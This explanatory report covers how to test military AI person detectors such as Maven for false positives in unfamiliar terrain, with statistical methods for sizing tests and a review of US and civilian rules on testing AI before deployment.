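The deadliest recent case that people have blamed on military AI is a US missile strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people. On the evidence available by 18 March 2026, the strike resulted from a different kind of error than a false detection. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, who attribute the strike to human analysts and outdated information. The school stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound that was probably on a target list compiled over decades. Newer satellite images showed added walls and a separate entrance, but the analysts missed the changes.

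The building was there, and the error was about who used it. The reporting does not describe a detector mistaking one object for another. It relies mostly on unnamed sources, and it was still unclear whether anyone had asked for computer vision to compare the old and new images.

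## How to design a test that finds these failures

In Somalia, analysts discovered Maven's errors after the project had deployed the software. A test could have exposed many of these errors earlier, but only if its images had differed from the training images about as much as images from a new country would. The usual tests use images that are more similar to the training images than that.

### Why a random split hides the problem

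Developers usually test a network on a random share of their labelled images and train it on the rest. This works badly for video. Suppose a team labels one frame per second from 20 ten-minute drone flights over dry country, which gives 12,000 frames, and sets aside a random 20 percent for testing. Only 4 percent of the test frames (0.2 × 0.2) will have both neighbouring frames in the test set too. The other 96 percent will have a near-copy in the training set, taken one second earlier or later.

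If the example camera from earlier looks straight down from 5 km, each frame covers about 175 by 98 m. A drone flying at 30 m/s moves 30 m between two labelled frames, so they share about 70 percent of their ground. If one frame is used for training and the other for testing, the network has already trained on most of the trees in the test, labelled and in the same sunlight. It can pass by memorizing them or by using only the "dark upright shape" shortcut.

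To avoid this, the team has to split the footage by something larger than a frame.

| What the team holds back | What is new in the test images | What may stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Random frames | Almost nothing | Terrain, light, season, camera, individual trees |
| Whole flights | Flight path and time of day | Terrain, season, camera |
| Whole locations | Ground, plants, buildings | Season, camera |
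| Whole seasons | Leaves, crops, sun height, clothing | Terrain, camera |
| Every image from one sensor | Resolution, noise, contrast | Terrain, season |

The choice of test locations can change the result a lot. In the camera-trap study by Beery and colleagues, the error on cropped pictures more than doubled at new locations.

A split by location also needs a gap between the training and test areas. If they share a border, frames near it show both, so the team should discard a strip at least one frame wide. Terrain and sensor type can also be impossible to separate. If a team filmed all its forest in thermal and all its desert in colour, holding back the forest changes both the terrain and the sensor, and either could cause a drop in accuracy. With only four or five regions, the team can train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each region. It should report the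 result for the worst region as well as the average, since the next country where the detector is used may resemble the worst one.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) learned from helping military programs with their tests that the first split of the data is usually wrong. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024) therefore advises teams to save some data for later. Saved data also protects against a slower leak, in which a team fits the model a little more closely to the test images each time it adjusts the model and tests on them again. Maven's team refined its software six times in about eight days during its first reported trial, so a fair final score would have needed footage that nobody had looked at during those days.

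The team can't leave this choice to a data-splitting tool. Terminus, a program in CDAO's list, divides a collection so that subgroups are represented without bias in the training and test sets. That is sensible for most purposes, but if the subgroups were biomes, it would put every biome in both sets and remove the difference between them that this test needs.

Kitware's *NAML 2026* (2026), an announcement by a software company that builds military test tools, points out that test engineers often have to verify performance claims without seeing the model's workings or its training data. A government tester in this position can't tell whether the model was trained on images of the same valley used for the test. The safest solution is to film new test footage after the supplier has delivered the model.

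### A test plan for a new biome

If a person detector was trained in dry country and a unit wants to use it over tropical farmland and forest, the test team first lists the conditions that could change its performance.

| Condition | Levels to test | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetation | Closed forest, palm plantation, scrub, rice fields | New shapes that resemble people or hide them |
| Sun | Below 20 degrees, above 60 degrees, night | Length of shadows, sun-warmed rocks and trunks |
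| Season | Wet, dry | Leaf cover, colour and temperature of the ground |
| Range | 2 km, 5 km | Number of pixels on a person |
| Sensor | Colour, thermal | Different cues and different false positives |

For each combination, the team needs scenes with and without people. Scenes without people are the better test for false positives, because every "person" box in them is wrong and nobody has to draw reference boxes. But someone must confirm that these scenes are empty. A closed training range that a ground team has searched is a more reliable choice than a valley that looks deserted on video.

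The team should pick these sites at random within each type of terrain. Picking only bare fields would make the rate too low for the region, and seeking out every stump and termite mound would make it too high. A collection of difficult objects is still useful for finding weaknesses, as long as the team reports those results separately.

For scenes with people, volunteers can carry GPS receivers so that the team knows where they are even when nobody can see them. The volunteers should stand, sit, crouch and lie down, because the system that eight Marines evaded had been trained only on people walking. They should also wear what local people wear and spend part of the time under trees.

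The team then runs the detector at the threshold operators will use and reports at least three numbers for each combination: false positives per square kilometre, false positives per hour, and recall. For false positives per square kilometre, the team counts a tree once, even if the detector draws a box around it in 98 successive frames. For false positives per hour, the team counts the tree each time a false detection of it interrupts the analyst, which may be 12 times if the drone passes it 12 times in an hour.

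A reasonable limit on false positives depends on how many people there are to find. In the valley described earlier, with 20 people in 100 square kilometres, the detector produced 16 correct boxes and 50 false ones. At 0.1 false positives per square kilometre, it would produce only 10 false ones, and precision would rise from 24 to 62 percent. The example camera, looking straight down from 5 km, films about 19 square kilometres of new ground per hour, so an analyst would get about two false alarms per hour at that limit. At the ten per square kilometre reported from Ukraine, the analyst would get about 190 per hour, or three every minute.

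The next table shows an example of such a report, with invented results from 30 square kilometres of empty ground and 30 volunteers in each combination.

| Combination | False positives per km² | False positives per hour | Volunteers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice fields, high sun, dry season, 5 km, colour | 0 | 0 | 28 of 30 |
| Palm plantation, low sun, dry season, 2 km, colour | 4.0 | 30 | 26 of 30 |
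| Closed forest, night, wet season, 5 km, thermal | 0.1 | 2 | 9 of 30 |

Pooled recall would be 70 percent, which isn't accurate for any of the three. The false positive rate in the forest looks good because the detector reports very little there, just as a detector that never drew a box would have no false positives.

### How much clean ground is enough

Finding no false positives does not mean that the rate is zero. Suppose errors occur independently across the ground at an average rate of λ per square kilometre. The chance of finding none in an area *A* is:

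P(none) = exp(−λ*A*)

The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance:

exp(−λ*A*) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / *A* ≈ 3 / *A*

If the detector makes no errors over 10 square kilometres, the team can claim only that the error rate is probably below 0.3 per square kilometre. To show that the rate is below 0.1, the team needs 30 square kilometres without an error. The detector can still pass if it makes a few errors, but the team then has to test it over a larger area.

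| False positives found | 95% upper bound | Area needed to show fewer than 0.1 per km² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / *A* | 30 km² |
| 1 | 4.7 / *A* | 47 km² |
| 2 | 6.3 / *A* | 63 km² |
| 5 | 10.5 / *A* | 105 km² |

Thirty square kilometres is the minimum, but even a good detector can easily fail a test that small. A detector with a true rate of 0.05 errors per square kilometre, half the limit, has only a 22 percent chance of making no errors (exp(−1.5)). At a rate of 0.01, the chance is 74 percent. A team that expects a few errors should plan for a larger area and fix both the area and the permitted number of errors before flying. Adding ground until the result looks good gives a bad detector extra chances to pass.

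If a detector finds all 29 volunteers in a test, its recall is probably above 90 percent, because a detector with 90 percent recall would find all 29 less than 5 percent of the time.

These requirements apply to each combination of conditions. The plan above has 96 combinations, or 80 without colour cameras at night. At 30 square kilometres per combination, the plan would take about 220 hours of flying without covering any ground twice. Flights at 2 km account for most of this time because the camera sees a narrower strip.

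A smaller plan would test 12 combinations in about 33 hours, chosen so that every possible pair of conditions, such as palms with low sun or the wet season with thermal imaging, occurs at least once. The team would find a problem caused by one or two conditions but could miss one that appears only when three coincide, such as palms in low sun at 5 km.

Testing more combinations also makes it more likely that the detector will pass at least one by luck. If it were exactly at the limit in all 12, that chance would be 46 percent. If the unit plans to use the detector wherever it passed, it needs about 55 clean square kilometres per combination to bring the chance back to 5 percent. If the unit will use the detector only after it passes all 12, 30 square kilometres each is enough.

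### Why a million frames may be one sample

The calculation uses area because counting frames would make the result look far better than it is. In an hour, a drone filming 30 frames per second records 108,000 frames. Adding up the ground shown in each would give about 1,860 square kilometres, and a test with no false alarms would seem to prove a rate below 0.002 per square kilometre. But the drone moves only 1 m between frames, so each spot appears in about 98 of them. The area actually covered is 19 square kilometres, which gives a bound of 0.16 per square kilometre. Drones also often circle, so an hour over one village may cover only 1 square kilometre. The bound is then 3 per square kilometre, however many frames the drone records.

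Even separate pieces of ground are not fully independent. The trees in one valley tend to be of the same few species, on the same soil, under the same sky. If the detector rejects one, it will probably reject its neighbours. Survey statisticians use a rough correction for this:

effective area = *A* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

Here *m* is the number of square kilometres per site, and ρ measures how similar results are within a site, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 10 square kilometres in each of three valleys and a ρ of 0.2, 30 square kilometres count as about 11, and the bound rises from 0.1 to 0.28. One square kilometre in each of 30 valleys still counts as 30, so the team should spread its flights as widely as it can. The same applies to volunteers, because ten people crossing one field in the same hour are closer to one test than to ten.

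### Simulated haze, blur and rain

Because flights are expensive, test teams also alter images they already have. The Pentagon's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) develops software for this and other kinds of model testing. Its Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), which Kitware builds, can add haze, raindrops on the lens, camera shake, poor focus and air turbulence. For some of these effects, it models the physics of a specific lens and sensor.

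In *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, RichardWebster and Veenhuis demonstrate such a test on a single drone picture. The small detector YOLO11n reported 5 people, 15 cars, 2 trucks and a motorcycle in the clear image. They then added haze in 30 steps and recalculated mAP at each. The mAP fell almost in a straight line and reached zero at a haze factor of about 2.5. The detector had already stopped finding small and distant objects at a factor of about 1. They attribute this partly to a depth map that thickens the haze towards the horizon, but their published code for the 30 steps doesn't pass a depth map to the haze function. The haze was therefore probably uniform, and small size alone may explain why the detector missed the distant objects.

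Raindrops gave less regular results because their effect depended on where they landed. When drops blurred an object's surroundings, the detector sometimes missed the object even though it was fully visible, which fits the earlier evidence that detectors rely on context.

This scoring method has a serious weakness for finding false positives, because it treats the detector's own output on the clear picture as correct. If one of the five "people" had been a tree, the tree would have counted as a correct person, and haze that removed the false box would have lowered the score. The score measures whether the detector's output stays the same, even if that output is wrong. A team looking for false positives should score against hand-drawn boxes instead. It should also run the detector on altered versions of pictures without people and count the boxes it draws.

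According to NRTK's *Validation and Trust* (2026), the toolkit's results are "indicative rather than authoritative" and can't serve as the only validation of a model. In February 2026, the developers were still collecting real degraded images to check whether the simulated ones were realistic, and support for video was still in development. The default settings assume colour images in visible light, and the toolkit does not model the full physics of thermal cameras. Adding effects one after another also may not match real conditions, where haze and sensor noise occur together. For thermal drone video, testers can therefore use NRTK to find weak points to examine in a flight test.

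*On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images* (2023) found few robustness benchmarks for aerial images and built two. To check whether simulation can be trusted, a drone team could follow the sequence that *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) sets out for self-driving cars. The sequence starts with altered recordings, moves to altering the live sensor feed of a moving car, and then tests whether training on altered data helps in real weather.

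### Rendered scenes and pasted objects

Rendering a scene lets the team add a palm tree to a desert, which applying haze or blur to existing images can't do. The team also knows exactly where every person in the scene is, or that there are none. It can move the sun through a whole day and view the same trunk from every angle. This makes rendering good for finding a narrow range of angles or shadows in which the detector starts to mistake a tree for a person. It gives poor estimates of how often this happens, because the rate depends on how the artist distributed the trees and how realistic the bark and leaves are. The team can check the rendering by recreating a place it has also filmed and seeing whether the detector makes the same errors in both.

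Pasting real objects into real images can help find the cause of an error. To learn whether Maven-style errors come from the new trees or the new ground, a team could cut out trees from both regions and paste them onto ground from both:

| | Familiar ground | New ground |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tree | Control | Effect of the ground |
| New tree | Effect of the tree | Both together |

If the detector mistakes new trees for people on both familiar and new ground, the team needs images of those trees as hard negatives. If it does so only on the new ground, the team needs images of those trees on that ground. The control images also have to contain a pasted tree, because cutting and pasting alone lowered accuracy in the experiment by Xiao and colleagues.

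### Searching for groups of errors

A team can list conditions to test in advance, such as vegetation and sun angle, but it may not think of termite mounds. Automatic searches look for groups of similar images on which a detector does badly. Many of these methods were designed for classifiers and describe each image as a whole, so they can't separate a correct box from a false one in the same image. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) adapts the approach to detectors.

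VISLIX crops each false positive and missed detection twice, once to the box itself and once to an area twice its size. An existing vision-language model turns each crop into a list of numbers, so that similar-looking crops get similar lists. The software joins the two lists, compresses them to ten numbers and finds dense clusters. It then assigns nearby correct detections to each cluster to estimate the cluster's precision and recall. Finally, a language model queries a vision-language model about what is in the crops and uses the answers to write a short explanation of the error. In one example, a car detector marked three barrels as a car, and the larger crop showed that they were in a motorcycle's sidecar.

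Such a search of a drone's false positives might produce a cluster of lone trunks on pale soil. The team would need to test that hypothesis on new footage, because a search through thousands of errors will always turn up some groups that look bad by chance, and the written explanation may be wrong. The method also ignores isolated errors, and it can't find a cluster of palm trees in a collection without palms. Much drone footage records the time, position and camera angle, so a team should first try the simpler method of sorting its errors by those.

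Saliency maps help show which parts of an image led to a single error. The simplest kind covers one small part of the image at a time and records how much the score drops. Suppose a tree has a "person" score of 0.91. If covering the trunk lowers it to 0.20 and covering the soil beside it lowers it to 0.55, the detector used both. A guide by the developers of NRTK combines it with saliency maps so that a tester can see how the important regions move as the image gets worse. But Yan and colleagues note that reading the maps takes expertise, makes it easy for people to see what they already expect, and doesn't scale to large collections. The maps also don't show how many other trees the detector would mark as people.

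### How much use JATIC has had

In November 2022, CDAO asked companies for prototypes of AI test and evaluation software (Bennet 2022, *DoD Office Launches Software Prototype Challenge for AI Test and Evaluation*). The program started with object detection and image classification, so it closely matches Maven's problem. Its tools now cover more than altered images. OpenTeams lists software that removes duplicate images, looks for accidental patterns that a network could learn as shortcuts, and measures how much operational images differ from training images. Another tool uses a model's detections to find likely mistakes in the hand-drawn labels. These tools address weaknesses that Maven's early data had or may have had.

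There is less public evidence that the military uses these tools. *JATIC Capability Demonstration* (Payne, 2025) describes a video in which a fictional test engineer tries out models from suppliers and the government. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* (2024) reports a one-year, $2.2 million award to continue the company's work and describes wider military adoption as a future goal. In March 2026, Kitware planned to demonstrate NRTK on operational data in a restricted session at a Navy workshop. This suggests that people in the military are trying the tools on real footage. It doesn't establish that a test has ever stopped a bad detector from reaching operators, although the military might well keep such a case secret.

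The Pentagon has since renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, the office is continuing its existing programs and also supports the Maven Smart System. Its head, Cameron Stanley, previously led Project Maven. The office therefore includes both the people who own the test tools and the people who need them, which should make a test of Maven's detectors easier to arrange but less independent.

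### Comparing the software with people

A rate of 0.1 false positives per square kilometre is hard to judge without knowing how often an analyst makes the same mistake, and Maven's early team did not have that figure. Manson told The Wire China that the people involved also doubted it was fair to compare software with analysts, because software could search areas that no human could cover.

Comparing a detector with human analysts frame by frame leaves out how much ground each can search in a given time. A fairer test gives the same number of hours to one group of analysts working without the software, another group working with it, and the detector running alone. The team then counts the people found and the false reports in each case. If the software lets analysts search ten times as much ground, the results will include that advantage.

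The correct answers must come from a source other than the analysts, such as the volunteers' GPS records. If the analysts draw the reference boxes, their answers are counted as correct by definition, and the test can't measure what they miss. The analysts should also work at their normal pace and see mostly empty ground, since people miss more targets when targets are rare.

The next step is a trial on real missions. The detector can first run unseen, with its boxes saved but not displayed, so that it can't distract anyone or influence a strike. Nobody has GPS records for strangers, but the team can estimate how many people both sides missed. Suppose analysts found 40 people, the software found 35, and 28 of them were the same:

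estimated total = 40 × 35 / 28 = 50

Together they found 47 people, so about three went unnoticed. This estimate assumes that their misses are independent. Someone under a thick canopy is hard for both to find, so the true number missed is probably higher.

To find out whether analysts will ignore the boxes or click "accept" on all of them, a team has to let them use the display, which a hidden trial doesn't do. In a guidebook, the Department of Defense (2025) treats human-machine teaming and calibrated trust as critical parts of testing during development, partly to avoid costly changes later. A team can measure trust directly by moving analysts from footage on which the detector does well to footage on which it does badly, and recording whether they start to reject more boxes.

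### After the detector enters use

Plants grow, seasons change and suppliers update the software, so a good test result goes out of date. CDAO's *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022) predicted that changes in the data would lower performance over time, and listed how to monitor fielded systems and when to intervene as open questions. CDAO's checklist for military programs, *Pathway to AI Readiness*, now includes whether programs have tools for continuous monitoring and clear indicators of when to retire a system.

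The daily number of false positives can serve as a simple warning sign. A detector that passed its test with 0.1 false positives per square kilometre and now surveys 200 square kilometres a day should produce about 20 a day. Random variation would rarely take that above 33, so a higher count is a reason to investigate. Analysts already generate most of the data when they dismiss boxes. But dismissals don't reveal missed people, so someone also has to check a random sample of frames without boxes. A tool that compares new images with the training set can give an earlier warning, although a large change in the images does not always make the detector worse.

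No test can cover every condition. Five conditions produced 80 combinations, and the list left out smoke, floods, snow and enemies who change what they wear. CDAO found that AI makes it harder to decide how much testing is enough. A practical response is to use the detector only in conditions it has passed. For example, the display could warn operators when the range or sun angle is outside the tested limits. This does not help with a condition nobody thought to list. Asking people outside the team to choose a few of the test sites would reduce that risk but not remove it.

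But the objection is weak when errors are as frequent as Maven's. If a detector averages ten false detections per square kilometre and they occur independently, the chance of finding none in a given square kilometre is about 1 in 22,000. In practice errors cluster, so a single field might still have none, but an afternoon of flights over several places in the new country would almost certainly have revealed them.

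## What military and civilian rules require before deployment

US policy requires the Pentagon to test weapon systems in realistic conditions, but a detector that only draws boxes around objects for an analyst may not count as part of a weapon system. The main rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which applies across the department and replaced a 2012 version. It covers autonomous weapon systems, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets an operator has selected.

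### When a detector counts as part of a weapon

The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous system includes weapons whose software identifies potential targets or points them out to operators, as Maven's boxes do, but the directive does not apply to unarmed platforms or to anything that is not a weapon system. The Pentagon's dictionary of military terms defines a weapon system as one or more weapons plus the equipment, personnel and services they need to be self-sufficient. A detector built into an armed drone's targeting display probably fits that definition, while one that marks people for an analyst in video from an unarmed ScanEagle probably does not.

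| Use of the detector | Likely category | Directive's testing rules apply | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks people for an analyst in video from an unarmed drone | Outside the directive | No | No |
| Marks targets for the operator of an armed drone, who selects what to attack | Semi-autonomous | Yes | No |
| Selects and shoots down missiles attacking a staffed base, while an operator supervises | Autonomous, but exempt from review | Yes | No |
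| Selects and attacks people without further action by an operator | Autonomous | Yes | Yes, twice |

The exemption in the third row covers only attacks on equipment, so a base-defence weapon that selected people as targets would need the review.

The first row leaves a gap because the directive doesn't apply to a detector on an unarmed drone, even though an analyst can accept its "person" box and pass the position to an artillery unit. If the detector has mistaken a tree for a person, the unit receives the tree's position as a target. Other department rules on buying and testing software would still apply. In July 2026, Tan argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions and pointed to a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

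### What the directive requires of a test

For the weapons it covers, the directive requires tests that give "sufficient confidence" that the system works as expected in realistic environments and against enemies who adapt. If the weapon uses AI, testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it using new data, as Maven's suppliers had to do in Ukraine.

Two provisions of the directive are relevant when a weapon moves to new terrain. The service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in the operational environment that call for more testing. An autonomous weapon that has already passed the senior review needs a new one if its intended environment differs "substantially" from the approved one. A move from Afghan desert to Philippine jungle seems substantial, but the directive does not define the word or mention vegetation or climate.

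The directive also sets no maximum rate of false positives and no minimum area to test. It defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. It leaves any minimum reliability thresholds to later work overseen by the under secretary for research and engineering. A detector with ten false positives per square kilometre could therefore meet the directive if officials judged that operators would catch the errors.

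Three senior officials review the weapon before development begins, and a second panel of three reviews it again before it enters use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sit on both panels. The second panel must verify that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions and that someone will monitor changes in its environment and data. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. The waiver clause does not mention the separate section on testing, so a weapon exempted from review should still be tested.

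There is no public example of reviewers asking about terrain. In a 2019 report, the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through the review under the 2012 version (cited in Human Rights Watch, 2023). When asked in January 2023 whether any had, a department official declined to discuss individual weapons.

The directive also requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An autonomous weapon that passes the review may still select targets without a human approving each one, although people often describe the requirement as a rule that a human must do so.

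### The directive in late 2026

These requirements may be about to change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the secretary of defense, whom the administration calls the secretary of war, 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. It is unclear whether the department has issued the new version, so the 2023 text may no longer be current. A law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), suggested that the update could bring a major change in policy on autonomous weapons. The White House's fact sheet on the memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), promises systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable" but gives no test for any of these qualities.

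The Pentagon approved a revised doctrine for choosing targets in April 2026. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, a new chapter describes an expected move from systems in which a human starts each action to ones in which AI starts it and a human monitors. The chapter does not itself authorize an autonomous weapon. But if "action" came to include attacks, a detector that now only suggests targets could become part of such a weapon and need the senior review. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

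Human approval is a weak safeguard if the person approving sees only the detector's box, as the artillery targeter case suggested. Witnesses made a similar point to Congress in September 2026, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

### Test offices, manuals and advice

The Pentagon's office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which Congress created in 1983, checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. By law, a major weapon program can't go into full production before operational testing. Directive 3000.09 gives the office authority to approve operational test plans for major programs and any others it oversees. In December 2024, the office also issued DoD Manual 5000.101 on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Unlike a guidebook, the manual is binding on the parts of the department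 it covers. The office concentrates on large programs, so a small software project such as the early Maven could still escape its direct attention.

The office has far fewer people to do this work than when it wrote the manual. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support. He called the lost functions redundant and expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. The office's legal duties did not shrink. No public measure shows how the cuts have affected tests of object detectors, but testing in several kinds of terrain takes more planning and analysis than testing in one.

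Most of the detailed guidance on testing AI is advisory. The directive makes the department's chief AI office responsible for guidance on testing AI in weapons, and that office published the recommendations described earlier on saving test data and monitoring fielded systems. A program manager can ignore those recommendations, or the department's 2025 guidebook, without necessarily breaking a rule. A 2023 report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that the Air Force lacked a standard, repeatable process for testing AI-enabled systems. It recommended that the Air Force make a senior leader responsible for the problem, which the Air Force is not obliged to do.

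The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, examined how closely programs follow such advice and published its results on 14 October. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises them. GAO surveyed officials from 10 of the more than 300 AI projects under way, including some that identify targets automatically. It asked about a 2021 memo that set out six principles for responsible AI, including verification and real-time monitoring. Most officials had taken at least first steps to follow the principles, but four said their project's requirements did not align with them, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

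Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate for all 300, and some were at an early stage, when teams may not have planned their monitoring. The answers still matter because monitoring is the main way to notice that a detector trained in one region is failing in another. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said that the 2021 document is a memo, not a department instruction. The rules are a little stronger for weapon systems because Directive 3000.09 separately requires their AI to be consistent with the department's ethical principles and its plan for responsible AI, while detectors outside the directive are covered only by the memo. The group that helps programs apply the principles could hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026.

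### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states are parties to the treaty. The United States signed it but never ratified it, so Article 36 does not bind the United States. The country reviews weapons under its own policy, and Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review whenever a service acquires or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

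The law forbids weapons that cannot distinguish between military targets and civilians. To judge whether a weapon that relies on a detector meets this rule, a lawyer needs the detector's error rates in the places where the military plans to use it. But Article 36 does not prescribe a method, set an error limit or require a state to publish the result. Lawyers can also disagree about whether a detector that only advises an analyst is a "means or method of warfare".

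The Pentagon is speeding up these reviews for counter-drone systems. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 memo in which Hegseth limited legal reviews of counter-drone weapons to 10 days once reviewers have the information they need. Non-weapon systems, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November, so some details may have changed. Ten days may be enough to read a good test report, but not to fly new tests if the report covers only one region.

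### A proposed test for protected emblems

*A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, a 2026 Just Security article, argues that the Pentagon should test whether targeting models recognise the red cross, red crescent and red crystal. These emblems mark people and objects, such as medics and ambulances, that the Geneva Conventions protect from attack. According to the article, the department has no specific requirement for such a test. It proposes that DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, add a test that a model fails if it recommends a strike where an emblem is present. Before a system is deployed, each regional commander would also have to confirm that testers had validated it for local aid workers and civilian conditions, because data from a distant region could make it less accurate.

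The commander's confirmation would address Maven's problem more directly than the emblem test would, because a person detector can recognise every red cross and still mark palm trees as people. But both proposals are useful because each specifies one error that a model must not make and assigns someone to check for it. Directive 3000.09 leaves each program to decide which errors to check for and who should check.

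With the example camera from earlier, a red cross one metre wide covers only about 11 pixels at 5 km, or 4 after the software shrinks the frame. An emblem on a medic's armband would cover about one pixel. A thermal camera records heat, not colour, so it may not show a painted emblem at night. Testers would need separate results for different ranges and sensors. A failure to detect an emblem could never be evidence that a target is lawful. The article acknowledges that enemies may misuse emblems but argues that this does not remove the duty to protect civilians. It adds that many aid groups use their own logos, which a model would have to learn separately.

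Two of the article's supporting claims are weaker than its proposal. It suggests that an algorithm may have helped select the car in the 2021 Kabul strike because people were loading containers into it, but Kraus writes that Maven played no part. It also bases the duty to take precautions partly on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, as if the treaty bound the United States, which has not ratified it. Customary international law, which the article also cites, is a better basis because it binds states whether or not they have ratified the treaty.

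### What carmakers do

Civilian engineers have standards for systems that cause harm without a fault. The main one for road vehicles is ISO 21448, from 2022. It covers foreseeable misuse and the limits of a system that works as its designers intended, while the older ISO 26262 covers faults such as a failed chip or a software bug. If a car mistakes a roadside tree for a pedestrian, brakes hard and is hit from behind, every component may have worked correctly. Maven's tree errors likewise came from the system's limits rather than from a fault.

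Under ISO 21448, engineers first describe what the system should do and where. They then look for conditions that could trigger a dangerous error, such as low sun on a lone tree trunk. For each one, they can improve the system, restrict its use or show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Tests of the listed conditions reduce the known hazards. Long drives on ordinary roads, random tests and monitoring after release help find the unknown ones. A military team could use much the same procedure, but an enemy will also search for situations in which the detector fails.

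ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification from 2024, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles. It covers the choice and quality of training data, safety requirements for the AI component, and monitoring in use. Neither ISO document is a law, so a company has to follow them only if a regulator or a contract requires it. Neither document limits how often a detector may mistake trees for people.

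The European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover a person detector on a European army's drone. If a rescue service later used the same detector to look for lost hikers, that use would no longer be exempt, and the specific duties would depend on how the Act classifies the system.

### A safety case for trees

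A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates for autonomous systems that use machine learning, in work for Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory. The main parts of their method are a claim about the system, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. A claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so engineers replace it with more precise claims until evidence directly supports each one.

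They then look for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt the case. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a log full of trees marked as people. An undercutting defeater only weakens the support for the claim. For example, if all the test flights were over one valley, the claim may be true, but the evidence does not establish it.

"The detector does not report trees as people" is also too vague, and no detector could satisfy it literally. A testable version might be "In this region's dry scrub, by day, at ranges of 2 to 5 km and with the colour camera, the detector marks fewer than 0.1 natural objects per square kilometre as people." The table sets out a short case for this claim, using the sample sizes calculated in the previous section.

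| Supporting claim | Evidence | Possible defeater | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The false positive rate is below the limit | No false "person" boxes over 30 square kilometres without people | All the ground is in one valley | Test one square kilometre at each of 30 random sites |
| The test ground held no people | A ground team searched it before each flight | Someone walked in later | Guard the access routes during the flight |
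| The detector still finds people | It found all 29 volunteers in separate tests | All of them stood upright in the open | Repeat with people crouching, lying down and under trees |
| The unit will use it only in the tested conditions | The display warns operators outside the tested range, light or region | Operators ignore the warning | Switch the boxes off outside those limits |
| The unit receives the version that passed | Matching software records | The supplier retrains the model overnight | Repeat the tests before release |

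The argument connecting these claims is that a detector that makes few errors in a fair sample of the region should make few in the rest of it, as long as the software and conditions stay the same. The third claim is necessary because a detector that never drew a box would pass the first. The fourth resembles the "environmental guard", a separate monitor for the conditions around the system, which Bloomfield and colleagues include in their templates along with a "health guard" and a "behaviour guard".

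If the team has no good answer to a defeater, it can narrow the claim. For example, a team that has flown only in the dry season can remove the wet season from its claim and from the permitted uses. Stating these limits makes a safety case more useful than a single accuracy figure, because a commander in another country can see at once that the evidence does not cover the local forest.

A long document can also give false reassurance. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had done the work badly and had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Asking people outside the project to look for defeaters makes this mistake less likely.

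### Field early, or prove it first?

Some officials want to give new systems to troops early and improve them with data from real operations. Others want proof that a system works in a region before anyone there relies on it.

In his January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth told the department that the risk of moving too slowly outweighs the risk of imperfect alignment, and he set up a board that can waive requirements not fixed by statute. It is unclear how far that power extends to Directive 3000.09, which is department policy rather than statute. His counter-drone memo applies a similar idea in more detail. Under the memo, commanders should weigh the danger of delay alongside the danger of using the system, and officials should grant interim or time-limited approval when tests point to low or manageable risk.

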